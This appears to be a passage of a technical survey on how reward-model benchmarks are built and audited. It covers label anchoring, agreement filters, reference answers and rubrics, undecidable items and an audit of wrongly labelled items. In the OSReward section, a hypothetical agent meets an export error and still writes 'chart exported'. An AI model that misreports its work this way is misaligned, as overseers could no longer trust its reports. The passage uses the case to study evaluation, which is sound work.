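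Many of these themes are open to interpretation, so adopting a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with definite answers, asking 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct any wrong figures they found accepted more errors than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors.

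Requiring verifiers to write an explanation only when they reject a label therefore probably encourages them to accept it. Asking for an explanation either way would remove that incentive, though it would mean more work. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when all of them saw the same proposed label. Requiring a second verifier to accept each item therefore adds little if the proposed label has swayed both verifiers.

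One small study found hardly any anchoring when annotators could see a model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70 to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels in a second round, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they kept the labels visible for another 160 texts. The extra time explains why builders are tempted to show the labels, but the study is weak evidence against anchoring, because there were only two annotators and they had already worked with the model's labels before the blind round.

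For pairs of responses, a machine can save much of the same effort without the risk that its label will sway the person checking it. The machine chooses which pairs are worth reviewing, and the person picks the better response without seeing which one the machine preferred, as in most of *LegalRewardBench*.

### Which items a filter removes

If the machine mislabels 15% of pairs and the person mislabels 20%, an agreement filter drops 29% of pairs. The machine is wrong and the person is right in 12% of all pairs, and the reverse is true in the other 17%, so more than half of the dropped machine labels are correct.

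The losses are worse on hard items, where both tend to make more mistakes. Suppose that a quarter of the pairs are hard, and that on those the machine is wrong 45% of the time and the person 50%. On the easy pairs, the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the person 10%. The average error rates are still 15% and 20%, but the filter now gives a different result:

| Pairs | Share before filtering | Kept by the filter | Share after filtering | Wrong labels after filtering |
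|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 86% | 84% | 0.6% |
| Hard | 25% | 50% | 16% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 77% | 100% | 7.8% |

The overall error rate is 7.8%, almost twice the 4.2% that the formula gives when applied to the average error rates. The person is guessing on the hard pairs, so the filter removes half of them at random and leaves the rest no more accurate than before. The benchmark then has fewer hard items, and nearly half of their labels are wrong. Strong reward models differ mainly on hard items, so these labels can easily determine how they rank.

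Yan and colleagues' results show that disputed items can separate models more clearly than ordinary items do. For a second benchmark, VerifyBench-Hard, they had five language models judge a large collection of responses and selected those on which the models split three to two. People then labelled 2,000 of these, and the researchers kept 1,000. They also tested GPT-4o and the open model gpt-oss-120b, neither of which was among the five. GPT-4o scored 93.2% on the ordinary benchmark and 72.6% on the hard one, while gpt-oss-120b scored 95.9% and 87.9%. The gap between the two models was less than three points on the ordinary benchmark and about 15 points on the hard one.

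GPT-4o's result on the hard benchmark is even poorer than it looks, because 70.9% of the responses there are wrong and a program that called every response wrong would score 70.9%. An agreement filter would not necessarily remove the same items, since on these items models disagreed with each other and not with a person. But both methods pick out items that are hard to judge, and a benchmark without such items could have made the two models look almost equal.

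Researchers who drop disputed items usually argue that these items have no right answer. Liu and colleagues say that two reports can have different advantages, with no clear winner. Malik and colleagues left whole categories out of their safety part, including subjective questions, unclear requests and requests that treat the model as a person, because people disagree about how a model should respond to them. This argument is a good one when the dispute is about taste or policy.

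It is less convincing for *LegalRewardBench*, which favours tasks with fairly clear criteria and has a reference answer for each prompt. If a student and the machine disagree about which response states a legal deadline correctly, one of them has probably made a mistake, and a third person could find out which. At the error rates used above, 29% of the pairs would need a third opinion. The builder could then correct the labels on many of the pairs the machine got wrong and keep those pairs.

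Keeping the pairs on which the verifier and the machine disagreed matters because an agreement filter leaves only labels that the machine proposed. If the builder tested the same machine on the benchmark, with the same rubrics and reference answers, it would score close to 100%, whatever its true error rate. A reward model that judged the responses better than the machine would lose a point wherever the machine and the verifier had made the same mistake, and most of the pairs on which it could have outscored the machine would be gone.

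## Information the labeller has and the reward model lacks

The labels in *LegalRewardBench* are based on rubrics that annotators built from reference answers, but the reward models tested on the benchmark normally receive only the prompt and two responses. Researchers call this extra material privileged information. It usually makes labels more accurate, but it can also produce labels that even a perfect reward model could not reliably predict from the prompt and responses alone.

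The term "privileged information" comes from Vladimir Vapnik, who used it for extra help that a teacher gives a learner, such as the reasoning behind a solution. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) applied it to judge models, in experiments that gave the information to the judge but not to the models that wrote the responses. In a reward-model benchmark, information is privileged if the labeller has it and the reward model under test does not, so a reference answer is no longer privileged if the tested model also receives it.

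Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of information that the judge has and the reward model lacks. A reference answer lets the judge compare solutions instead of solving the problem. Grading guidelines specify what to look for, such as whether an omelette recipe mentions adding a splash of cold water. Ratings of other responses to the same prompt can serve as worked examples. For images and sound, a written description or transcript supplies details that a judge model might miss. An earlier version of their paper also lists stored search results.

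In one example, a user asks for a wifi password, and an image shows that the password is the solution to an integral. One response just gives 3.141592653. The other works through an integration by parts and arrives at 2.718281828. The second looks more careful, but a judge with the correct answer, 3.141592653, can see that it is wrong.

### What the extra information buys

Zhou and colleagues gave grading guidelines to two Gemini models and tested them on the original RewardBench. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 88.1% to 94.4%, which would have put it third on the leaderboard of February 2025, ahead of nearly all the dedicated reward models. The cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 82.1% to 88.0%, so with guidelines it did as well as the larger model without them. (Some of those guidelines came from the benchmark's own labels, a problem discussed below.)

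The models were also tested on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, and their ratings were compared with the average of five human graders. An individual grader's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with that average, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Both Gemini models exceeded this when given reference answers, guidelines and image descriptions. The reference answer helped most, adding more than 0.20 to the correlation. The extra information also improved human grading, but by less.

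On competition mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with expert graders was about 0.34 without the reference solutions and 0.71 with them. A simple program that only compared final answers reached 0.60. With the solutions, the model did better than the program, presumably because it could also give credit for good reasoning.

Privileged information does not remove every bias. Without it, 73.3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes on Vibe-Eval were consistent with a preference for longer responses, compared with 63.6% with it. The share consistent with a preference for formatted text fell from 20.0% to 9.1%, but the share consistent with a preference for the model's own responses went from 43.3% to 45.5%. A builder who labels with a judge model should therefore keep that model's own responses out of the benchmark, even if the judge has an answer key.

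Newer models benefit too. *LegalRewardBench* tested five models with and without the reference answer. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Model | All tasks, without reference | All tasks, with reference | Writing, without reference | Writing, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85 | 91.81 | 82.66 | 85.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.65 | 83.43 | 71.77 | 66.53 |
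| GPT-5.2 | 80.54 | 88.73 | 77.42 | 83.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.84 | 86.14 | 75.40 | 78.23 |
| GPT-4o | 74.61 | 79.30 | 68.55 | 65.32 |

Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored nearly as high with the reference answer as Claude Opus 4.7 did without it. GPT-5.2 had the largest gain in any category, rising from 78.89% to 93.92% on decision tasks. This makes sense because the reference gives the sentence or outcome that the responses try to predict. The reference also helped Qwen3-8B more than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 legal preference pairs raised its accuracy from 75.69% to 78.96% at best, while the original model scored 82.26% with the reference in its prompt.

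Part of this gain may be circular, because the labels are based on the same reference answers that the model is given. A correct reference also brings the model closer to the truth, but the model's score may rise even when the reference contains a mistake.

### Rubrics written by people and by models

A judge model can write a rubric for itself, which would make a human rubric unnecessary if the two were equally good. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this on 1,147 pairs from existing benchmarks. People wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually four to six yes-or-no questions. Each judge model then compared the responses with no rubric, with one it had written itself and with the human one. These are some of the results, in percent:

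| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Some scores in the first column are below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers favoured pairs in which the rejected response was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. All the models tested this way scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. Sampling more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two criteria from the human rubric.

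Across five methods of generating them, the model-written rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of their own criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. *LegalRewardBench* also found little benefit from having models write their own rubrics. The scores of four of the five models changed by less than 1.3 points, and Kimi K2.5's fell by almost nine.

One RubricBench prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires a response to notice that the interest rate is missing, ask for it and avoid calculating with a guess. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates the savings. Any careful reader can see that the rate is missing, but some users would rather get an estimate with a stated assumption than be asked for the rate. The human rubric therefore gives the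 judge both a detail it overlooked and the policy the annotators prefer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole gap to models' failure to write good criteria, but some of it may come from policies that a model had no way of knowing.

### Facts that the tested model cannot infer

An individual user's preferences are the clearest example of information missing from the prompt. Each item in *Personalized RewardBench* comes with a rubric of about five points that a particular user wanted an answer to cover. The language model that wrote the chosen response had this rubric, and the annotators used it in their ratings. In the main test, the reward model receives only the question and the responses, without the rubric or the user's earlier questions.

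Under these conditions, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas. With the rubric and the user's history, it scored between 97.78% and 99.09%. The researchers conclude that the labels are consistent and that reward models fail to infer what users want. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from the main test, which gives a model almost no information about what the user wants. Two people can ask the same question and want different things, and a model given only the question can't distinguish between them.

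Models still score well above 50% because many personal wishes are also common sense. In one item, a user's rubric includes communicating with a supervisor, but most people would prefer the response that recommends a planned conversation even without that rubric. Style might also play a part, though it is probably not the main explanation. Simple classifiers trained on the benchmark's own pairs got 61 to 65% right using only function words or features such as sentence length, but paraphrasing every response changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

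The user's history contains some of the missing information, but reward models have trouble using it. Adding ten of the user's past questions and their descriptions to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate on average. Training a separate model to predict a rubric from the history recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

When an AI agent operates a computer, the reward model may lack information about what happened on the screen. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 1,019 agent runs in web browsers, on phones and on desktop computers. Three annotators independently labelled each run as a success or a failure after reviewing every screenshot and the agent's reasoning and action at every step. Two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judge models received the same text but only the last five screenshots of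 each run, which could last 100 steps.

Suppose an agent tries to export a chart at step 20, gets an error message, writes "chart exported" and moves on. An annotator sees the error message. A judge model given only the agent's text and the last five screenshots sees the claim but not the error, so it has no evidence of the failure unless one of those screenshots shows that the file is missing.

The missing screenshots don't seem to cause many of the current judges' errors. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen, accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. But current judges may just make little use of screenshots, and a judge that used them better could lose more accuracy from the missing ones.

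Other facts never appear on the screen. Programs that verify desktop tasks can open files and run commands to check whether a change was saved. Even the best judge models disagreed with such programs on about a quarter of desktop verdicts in existing benchmarks. Sun and colleagues point to lenient judges and to faults in the programs and tasks. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the verdict depends on file contents that no screenshot showed.

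OSReward closes two other gaps well. Annotators counted an answer as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or verified it through the computer, even if it was correct, and the judge models' prompt contains the same rule. Without that rule, a judge would have had no reason to reject a lucky guess. People other than the writer also screened each instruction and removed ambiguous ones before any agent attempted them, which helped cut about 1,500 candidates to about 800.

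Some labels depend on which of several valid answers the benchmark's builder had in mind. Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, and the answer key gives 13. If the labeller follows the key and rejects 17, a reward model cannot use knowledge of mathematics to predict the label. The problem is harder to notice when a coding task allows two conventions but its tests accept only one, as happened with some of the extra tests for MBPP.

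### Likeness to the reference answer

A labeller with a reference answer may reward responses for resembling it. VerifyBench shows how often models make this mistake by having them judge whether a single response is correct, given a reference answer. GPT-4o was right on 94.8% of numerical answers overall but on only 87.1% of those with several values. Yan and colleagues found that models often rejected the right values when they came in a different order. GPT-4o was right on 78.1% of equations, where a common mistake was to reject a correct expression that the response hadn't simplified.

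People made the final labels in VerifyBench, so these mistakes only lower the tested models' scores. If a builder used the same models to label a benchmark and nobody corrected their mistakes, those mistakes would become label errors.

The problem is harder to see in prose. There are many good ways to draft an indictment, and a reference answer shows only one. This could be why two of the five models in *LegalRewardBench* did worse on writing tasks when they had the reference. The evidence is weak, since there are only 124 writing pairs and the drops were about seven pairs for Kimi K2.5 and four for GPT-4o. A builder could test for this by asking another expert to write a second reference answer, relabelling a sample with it and counting how many labels change.

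A response's similarity to a rubric can have the same effect. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the chosen responses have 1.6 to 1.8 times as much word overlap with the user's rubric as the rejected ones. Gemini 3 Flash's near-perfect score with the rubric may therefore come partly from matching words as well as from understanding what the user wanted.

### Knowing which response was supposed to be wrong

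When a builder asks a language model to write a response with an error in it, the builder knows which response in the pair should be worse before reading either. The reward model lacks this information. The builder's knowledge doesn't replace a check of the content, because the language model may fail to insert the error, or the response that was supposed to be correct may contain a mistake of its own.

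*Personalized RewardBench* shows roughly how often such instructions fail. Its annotators read every response and found a problem with one or both responses in 156 of the 2,830 pairs (5.5%). After a model rewrote those responses, 26 pairs still needed work. Without the check, all 156 pairs would have gone into the benchmark, though not all would have had misleading labels, because some of the complaints were about accuracy or helpfulness rather than the user's wishes.

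Failed errors do more damage when an item has several rejected responses. Suppose that 5% of the responses that should contain an error are in fact as good as the chosen one. In a benchmark of pairs, a perfect reward model would have to guess on 5% of items and would score 97.5%. With three rejected responses per item, about 14% of items would contain at least one that was as good as the chosen response. If failures are independent and occur with probability $q$, a perfect model that picks at random among equally good responses has an expected accuracy of

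$$\frac{1-(1-q)^4}{4q}$$

which is 92.7% when $q$ is 0.05.

### Rubrics and guidelines written with the answers in view

A rubric can also contain information about the responses. Suppose a prompt asks how to dry wet leather boots. The rubric's writer has already read both responses and prefers the one that recommends stuffing the boots with newspaper, so they add "mentions newspaper" to the rubric. The other response recommends a fan, which also works. Anyone who applies the rubric will agree with the writer's preference, and the high agreement will look like evidence that the label is right.

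For this reason, Zhang and colleagues did not show the responses to the rubric writers. Two annotators wrote criteria from the prompt alone, and a senior reviewer combined the two versions, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. A rubric written this way may not separate the two responses. In one RubricBench item about drinking water, both responses met every criterion, and the judge model made up a new one to choose between them. For some spot checks, the researchers tried the rubrics on other responses, which can reveal that a rubric is too weak without tailoring it to the pair in the benchmark.

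The guidelines that Zhou and colleagues used on RewardBench raise a different problem, because they gave the tested judge models information derived from the labels. For each subset of the Chat and Safety categories, the researchers showed 20 rated responses to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked it to write general guidelines, which the judge models then used on every prompt in the subset. For the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories, the researchers wrote a single guideline by hand.

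The category scores show how much of the gain this could affect. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose by 4.3 points on Chat and 7.2 on Safety, where the guidelines came from ratings. It rose by 9.1 on Chat Hard and 4.8 on Reasoning, where they did not. The overall score is the average of the four categories, so Chat and Safety contributed 2.9 of the 6.3 points. More than half of the gain would remain even if the guidelines for those two categories had no value.

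Guidelines based on 20 ratings may describe real quality or just how the builder made the subset. Much of the Chat category pairs a strong model's responses with a weaker model's, so a guideline might describe the strong model's style. Zhou and colleagues read the guidelines and considered them general. Leaving the 20 rated responses out of the score would remove the direct overlap, but the remaining pairs came from the same models and could share the same clue. A better test would use the guidelines on pairs that someone else built differently.

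### The ceiling on a perfect score

An item is undecidable if even an expert could not work out its label from what the tested reward model sees. Suppose that a share $u$ of the pairs in a benchmark are undecidable and that their labels are equally likely to favour either response. A perfect reward model gets all the other pairs right and half of these, so its expected accuracy is

$$(1-u) \times 1 + u \times \frac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{u}{2}$$

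If 10% of pairs are undecidable, a reward model's expected accuracy is at most 95%, because a guess between two responses is right half the time. With four responses per item, a guess is right only a quarter of the time, so if a fraction $u$ of items is undecidable, the ceiling is $1 - 3u/4$.

| Undecidable items | Ceiling for pairs | Ceiling for best-of-4 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 96.3% |
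| 10% | 95% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 85% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% |

Undecidable items also narrow the score gap between good and bad reward models. If two models are right on 90% and 80% of decidable pairs, and a fifth of all pairs are undecidable, their expected scores are 82% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. Guessing on the undecidable pairs adds random variation too. With 1,000 pairs, 200 of them undecidable, this variation has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in a model's score, which can be enough to swap two neighbours in a ranking.

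Many items are only partly decidable because the visible evidence favours one response without settling which one the label favours. If an expert who saw only the model's input would expect the label to favour response A with probability $p$, the best possible accuracy on that item is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Even a perfect model therefore loses an average of 0.3 points on a pair with $p = 0.7$ and 0.5 points on a pair with $p = 0.5$.

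A benchmark's ceiling can't be inferred from the best score so far. If 76% were the ceiling for *Personalized RewardBench*, and each pair were either fully decidable or a coin toss, 48% of the pairs would be undecidable. But a better model might beat 76% without seeing the rubric. In RubricBench, judges with human rubrics reached about 85%, which would similarly imply that 30% of pairs were undecidable. But Zhang and colleagues found that some of the errors had another cause. In one case, a judge noted that a response failed a mandatory criterion and chose it anyway.

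A model can also score above the ceiling if a feature other than quality, such as response length, predicts the label. If experts have estimated the ceiling at 90% and a reward model scores 96%, the builder should look for such a feature.

### Hard items and undecidable items

There is a good argument for labels that go beyond what a grader can see. A proof with a subtle gap is wrong even if no current reward model can find the gap. If builders kept only labels that an unaided grader could confirm, a convincing false answer would count as good, and the benchmark would favour reward models that are easy to fool. Zhou and colleagues wanted to solve this problem, since a judge model is least reliable on tasks it can't do itself.

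The argument justifies including hard items, but not items the reward model lacks the information to decide. Everything needed to find a gap in a proof is on the page, so a better reward model could find it, and the label tests the model's judgement. A label based on a user's unstated wish can also be true, but it doesn't test judgement, because no amount of skill would reveal the wish.

Items that depend on outside facts are harder to classify. An expert with a law library can check whether a response quotes a statute correctly, while a reward model without a search tool must have memorised it. The builder should therefore specify which sources the expert may use. Some items also depend on when the question was asked. Zhou and colleagues give the example "What happened in the last SNL episode?" (*Saturday Night Live*, an American comedy programme), which is undecidable unless the model has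 the date of the question. With the date, the episode can be looked up.

Undecidable items can still be useful for measuring a complete system. A company that plans to check its agents with a judge model and five screenshots needs to know how many failed runs the judge will pass, including runs that failed too early for the screenshots to show it, so it should keep every item. To find out which of two judge models is better, it should use only the decidable items, because a good reward model would score both responses to an undecidable item about equally, and ordinary accuracy gives no credit for that.

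When scores are low, it is easy to confuse hard runs with undecidable ones. OSReward has a subset of 284 difficult runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. The best judge model scored 69.7% on this subset, the same as a program that calls every run a failure. The senior reviewers reached a verdict on these runs, so the runs were probably hard but decidable for a person with the complete record. A judge with five screenshots may still have lacked the information to decide them.

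Sun and colleagues also report that for 99% of runs, at least one judge model in a pool gave the right verdict. There are only two possible verdicts, so if seven judges tossed coins, at least one would be right 99.2% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the evidence was there for a good judge to find.

### Finding undecidable items and dealing with them

A benchmark builder can start by testing the same judge model with and without the information that only the labeller has. Yan and colleagues did this on VerifyBench, where Qwen3-32B scored 95.80% with the reference answer and 78.90% without it. Most of the larger models lost between 8 and 18 points. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, did equally badly either way, so the test is informative only if the judge is capable enough to use the information.

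The size of the drop doesn't show what caused it. Qwen3-32B lost 17 points on reasoning problems that are mostly solvable from the prompt, so most of that loss must come from difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy differed by 23 to 25 points on *Personalized RewardBench*, where the missing information was often not in the prompt. Items that the judge gets right with the information and wrong without it are worth checking. A list of these items will miss about half of the undecidable pairs, because the judge guesses those correctly.

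Experts can then check whether the items are decidable. They should see only the input the tested model receives and choose one response or answer "cannot tell". Afterwards, they should read the privileged information and say whether they could have reached the label without it. This second step separates undecidable items from hard ones, which an expert may fail to decide for lack of knowledge or time. If experts found 20 undecidable pairs in a random sample of 200, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14%, and the accuracy ceiling would lie between about 93% and 97%. *Personalized RewardBench* gave its annotators the rubrics, so their ratings can't provide such an estimate.

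Builders can repair many undecidable items by adding the missing fact to the prompt, such as the date, the user's stated wishes or the rule that annotators followed. They should move the rest to a separate set or remove them.

If the reward model lacks the reference answer, the builder can add a separate track that provides it. VerifyBench gives the tested model the reference answer because developers who train reasoning models usually have reference answers and need a model to compare responses with them. Yan and colleagues also turned the same responses into ordinary pairs and tested reward models on them without the references. One reward model that had scored 93.3% on RewardBench scored 63.5% on these pairs. The best of the specialised reward models scored 78.0%.

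The two tracks should have separate scores because they test different skills. A model that sees the reference answer mostly has to recognise whether two answers are equivalent, while a model that doesn't see it has to judge the reasoning. The rankings can also differ. On *LegalRewardBench*, Kimi K2.5 ranked narrowly second among the five models when they had no reference answers, and fourth when they had them. A developer with no answer key for the responses a reward model will score should use the ranking without references.

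The people who write a rubric should see neither the candidate responses nor the labels, and any ratings used to derive guidelines should come from a different collection. If the rubric doesn't distinguish between the responses in a pair, someone else can revise it using other responses to the same prompt, but the builder shouldn't ask the original author to read the pair and add a criterion. If the revised rubric still doesn't distinguish between them, the label needs support from another source.

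## Wrong labels in published benchmarks and the reward models that agree with them

A published label can be wrong even when the prompt and responses contain everything needed to judge them. Land and Bikel looked for such labels in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. Four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) test reward models or judge models, and the other three are multiple-choice tests in science and mathematics. Rereading every item by hand was impractical, so they collected answers from 114 models and used the pattern of answers to identify suspect labels.

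Strong models usually match a correct label more often than weak models do. When the label is wrong, strong models tend to match it less often, because a model that judges the two responses correctly picks the other one.

### A curve for each item

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions from the same table of answers. Land and Bikel used a version with four parameters per item. The probability that model $m$ matches the label of item $i$ is

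$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

$\theta_m$ is the model's ability, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which the curve is steepest, and $a_i$ controls how steep it is there. The probability of matching the label is $c_i$ for a very weak model, or about one half if it guesses between two responses, and rises to the ceiling $d_i$ for an extremely strong one.

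For a hypothetical item with $a = 2$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and a ceiling of 1, a model one standard deviation below average matches the label 56% of the time, and one a standard deviation above average matches it 94% of the time. If the ceiling is 0, the figures are 44% and 6%. A hard item with a correct label also has a ceiling near 1, but its curve rises only at high ability.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the better models did better, as expected. They then kept the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. The suspicion score is

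$$S_i = L_{i,0} - L_{i,1}$$

Here $L_{i,0}$ and $L_{i,1}$ are the average log-likelihoods per model for the curves with ceilings of 0 and 1, respectively. They measure how well each curve predicts which models matched the label. The test flags an item when its score is positive, which means that the curve with a ceiling of 0 fits better.

The forced comparison is more complicated than fitting the ceiling and flagging the items where it is low, but the fitted ceiling was above 0.999 for 12,357 of the 19,164 items, which leaves little to rank them by. The fit also sometimes converged to a poor solution. For one wrongly labelled item in RewardBench 2, the fitted ceiling was 0.73, which looks fairly harmless, while the forced comparison flagged the item.

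### What the audit flagged

The test flagged 874 items, or 4.6% of those fitted. Land and Bikel then had GPT-5.4 classify each label as correct, wrong or subjective. Among the 200 most suspicious items, not counting subjective ones, 95% of the labels were wrong. Of all the flagged items, 81% were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

Three percent of the 18,290 unflagged items, or about 550, have doubtful labels. The flagged items contain about 710 more, so the test finds only a little more than half of the doubtful labels.

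The shares below come from adding up the appendix's counts for each part of a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items fitted | Flagged | Share | Part with the largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% | Chat, 13% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% | Precise instruction following, 21% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% | Chat, Hard comparisons, 32% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% | Knowledge, 14% |
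| Science and mathematics tests | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% | GPQA Diamond, 4% |

Some flagged labels are correct and the test misses many wrong ones, so these shares are not error rates. The shares also leave out 1,822 items that Land and Bikel removed before fitting, mostly because every general model gave the same answer. Most of those items have correct labels, so including them would lower the shares somewhat. In RM-Bench, one bad response can spoil several items, because each response appears in three comparisons.

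Every general model had rejected the label on 27 of the removed items. Land and Bikel checked these items by hand and judged 22 labels wrong and five subjective.

Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models reject the label is much simpler than the full test and gives most of the benefit. Its precision in the top 200 was 91.5%. The full test also works with fewer models, but its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

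### Three ways labels go wrong

The most common cause of wrong labels was the rule that produced them. In one part of RewardBench, the rejected response is an answer to a slightly different question. One user asks why their 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The chosen response recommends a smooth surface and a compatible material. The rejected response suggests glue, a warmer print bed, a wider base for the print and several other remedies. It answers the user's question better than the chosen response does, but the rule labels it as worse because it was written for a different question.

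Other labels were already wrong in the source data. One JudgeBench problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The original textbook answer is 209.1 metres. When MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question, the key changed to 198.7, although 209.1 was still an option. JudgeBench copied the faulty key. Its chosen response gives 198.7 and its rejected response gives 202.7, so both are wrong.

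The remaining items have no single best answer. One prompt asks for a creative slogan for an environmental charity. The chosen slogan is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one is a more poetic line about nature's symphony. Land and Bikel consider the choice a matter of taste.

RM-Bench's concise responses are the largest group of suspicious items. Some have lost the content that made them correct. For example, one prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected response includes a working program. Hard comparisons are meant to reveal reward models that prefer style to correctness, so a reward model that prefers the program is marked wrong and appears to be biased towards length. Such errors partly explain the low Hard scores of many reward models on chat.

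### How far to trust the audit

A language model, GPT-5.4, supplied most of the verdicts behind the precision figures. For each item, it read up to three models' arguments for the label and up to three for the strongest alternative. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing its answers hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items. A bias shared by all strong models would be a bigger problem. If they all overrate detailed answers, they will reject RM-Bench's concise ones, the test will flag those items, and GPT-5.4 will tend to agree that the labels are wrong.

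Land and Bikel reduced this risk by reading the items outside GPQA Diamond with scores above 0.05 themselves, 522 by their counts. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes defended labels they considered debatable. One RewardBench 2 item required at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. The chosen response has seven valid ones and a rejected response has eight, so both fail. GPT-5.4 accepted the label, apparently because it relied on other models' incorrect counts.

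GPQA Diamond offers a rough check on how often the test flags correct labels. Experts wrote its science questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly, so Land and Bikel treated all 165 fitted labels as correct. The test still flagged six of them (3.6%), not far below the 4.6% rate for all items. These errors seem to come from questions on which weak models guess and strong models agree on a tempting wrong answer.

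The flagged items are therefore a list for people to review, as Land and Bikel also describe them. If a builder automatically reversed every flagged label, the benchmark would agree more closely with today's strongest models, including where those models are wrong.

### The check that found 98% agreement

An earlier check of RewardBench found almost no errors. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) relied heavily on the benchmark in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, so they checked its labels on 50 of the items that their ten best models most often got wrong. Three senior doctoral students in computer science, all specialising in language processing, annotated each item. Their majority verdict matched the published label on 49 of the 50 items (98%).

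One disagreement in 50 would fit the audit well if the 50 were a random sample. Judging by the audit's figures, roughly 3 to 5% of RewardBench's labels are wrong or subjective, so a random 50 would contain about two such labels. One disagreement in 50 is also compatible with any error rate up to about 11%.

But Ahrabian and colleagues chose items that good models often got wrong instead of sampling at random, which is close to the simple method that Land and Bikel found so effective. Suppose they drew their 50 from a pool of 300 such items (an invented figure), and 35 of the 300 had wrong or subjective labels, about half the number the audit found in RewardBench. The sample would then contain about six on average, and the chance of drawing no more than one would be about 1%. So the two results conflict somewhat.

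Differences between the models probably explain part of this. Ahrabian and colleagues used reward models with at most about 10 billion parameters, all trained on the same small dataset, and the best one trained by regression scored 88.1% on RewardBench. Models like these make many real mistakes, so the items they miss are often hard rather than mislabeled. Land and Bikel's strongest models were frontier systems from as late as 2026, which are less likely to miss an item because it is hard. The standards also differed. An annotator forced to choose between two equally good responses will agree with the label half the time, while the audit counts such an item as subjective.

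The individual examples are better evidence than either percentage. In one RewardBench item, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The chosen response is a refusal. The rejected one includes a template, a disclaimer that the assistant is not a lawyer, and a recommendation to consult one. RewardBench clearly contains some bad labels, although most are probably right. The 98% figure does not apply to RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench, where the audit flagged larger shares.

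### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a reward model picks the better of two responses with probability $a$, and that a share $e$ of the labels are wrong. If the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, it scores a point when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong:

$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

The difference between two models therefore shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2e$.

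| Wrong labels | Model with 80% true accuracy | Model with 90% true accuracy | Gap | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 100% |
| 5% | 77% | 86% | 9 points | 95% |
| 10% | 74% | 82% | 8 points | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 74% | 6 points | 80% |

Independent label errors make the ranking less precise but don't favour any model, so a larger benchmark can make up for them. A perfect model loses a point on each wrongly labelled pair, twice what it loses on average on an undecidable pair. Errors are also unevenly spread. If a quarter of the labels in RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons were wrong, a real ten-point gap between two models there would shrink to five.

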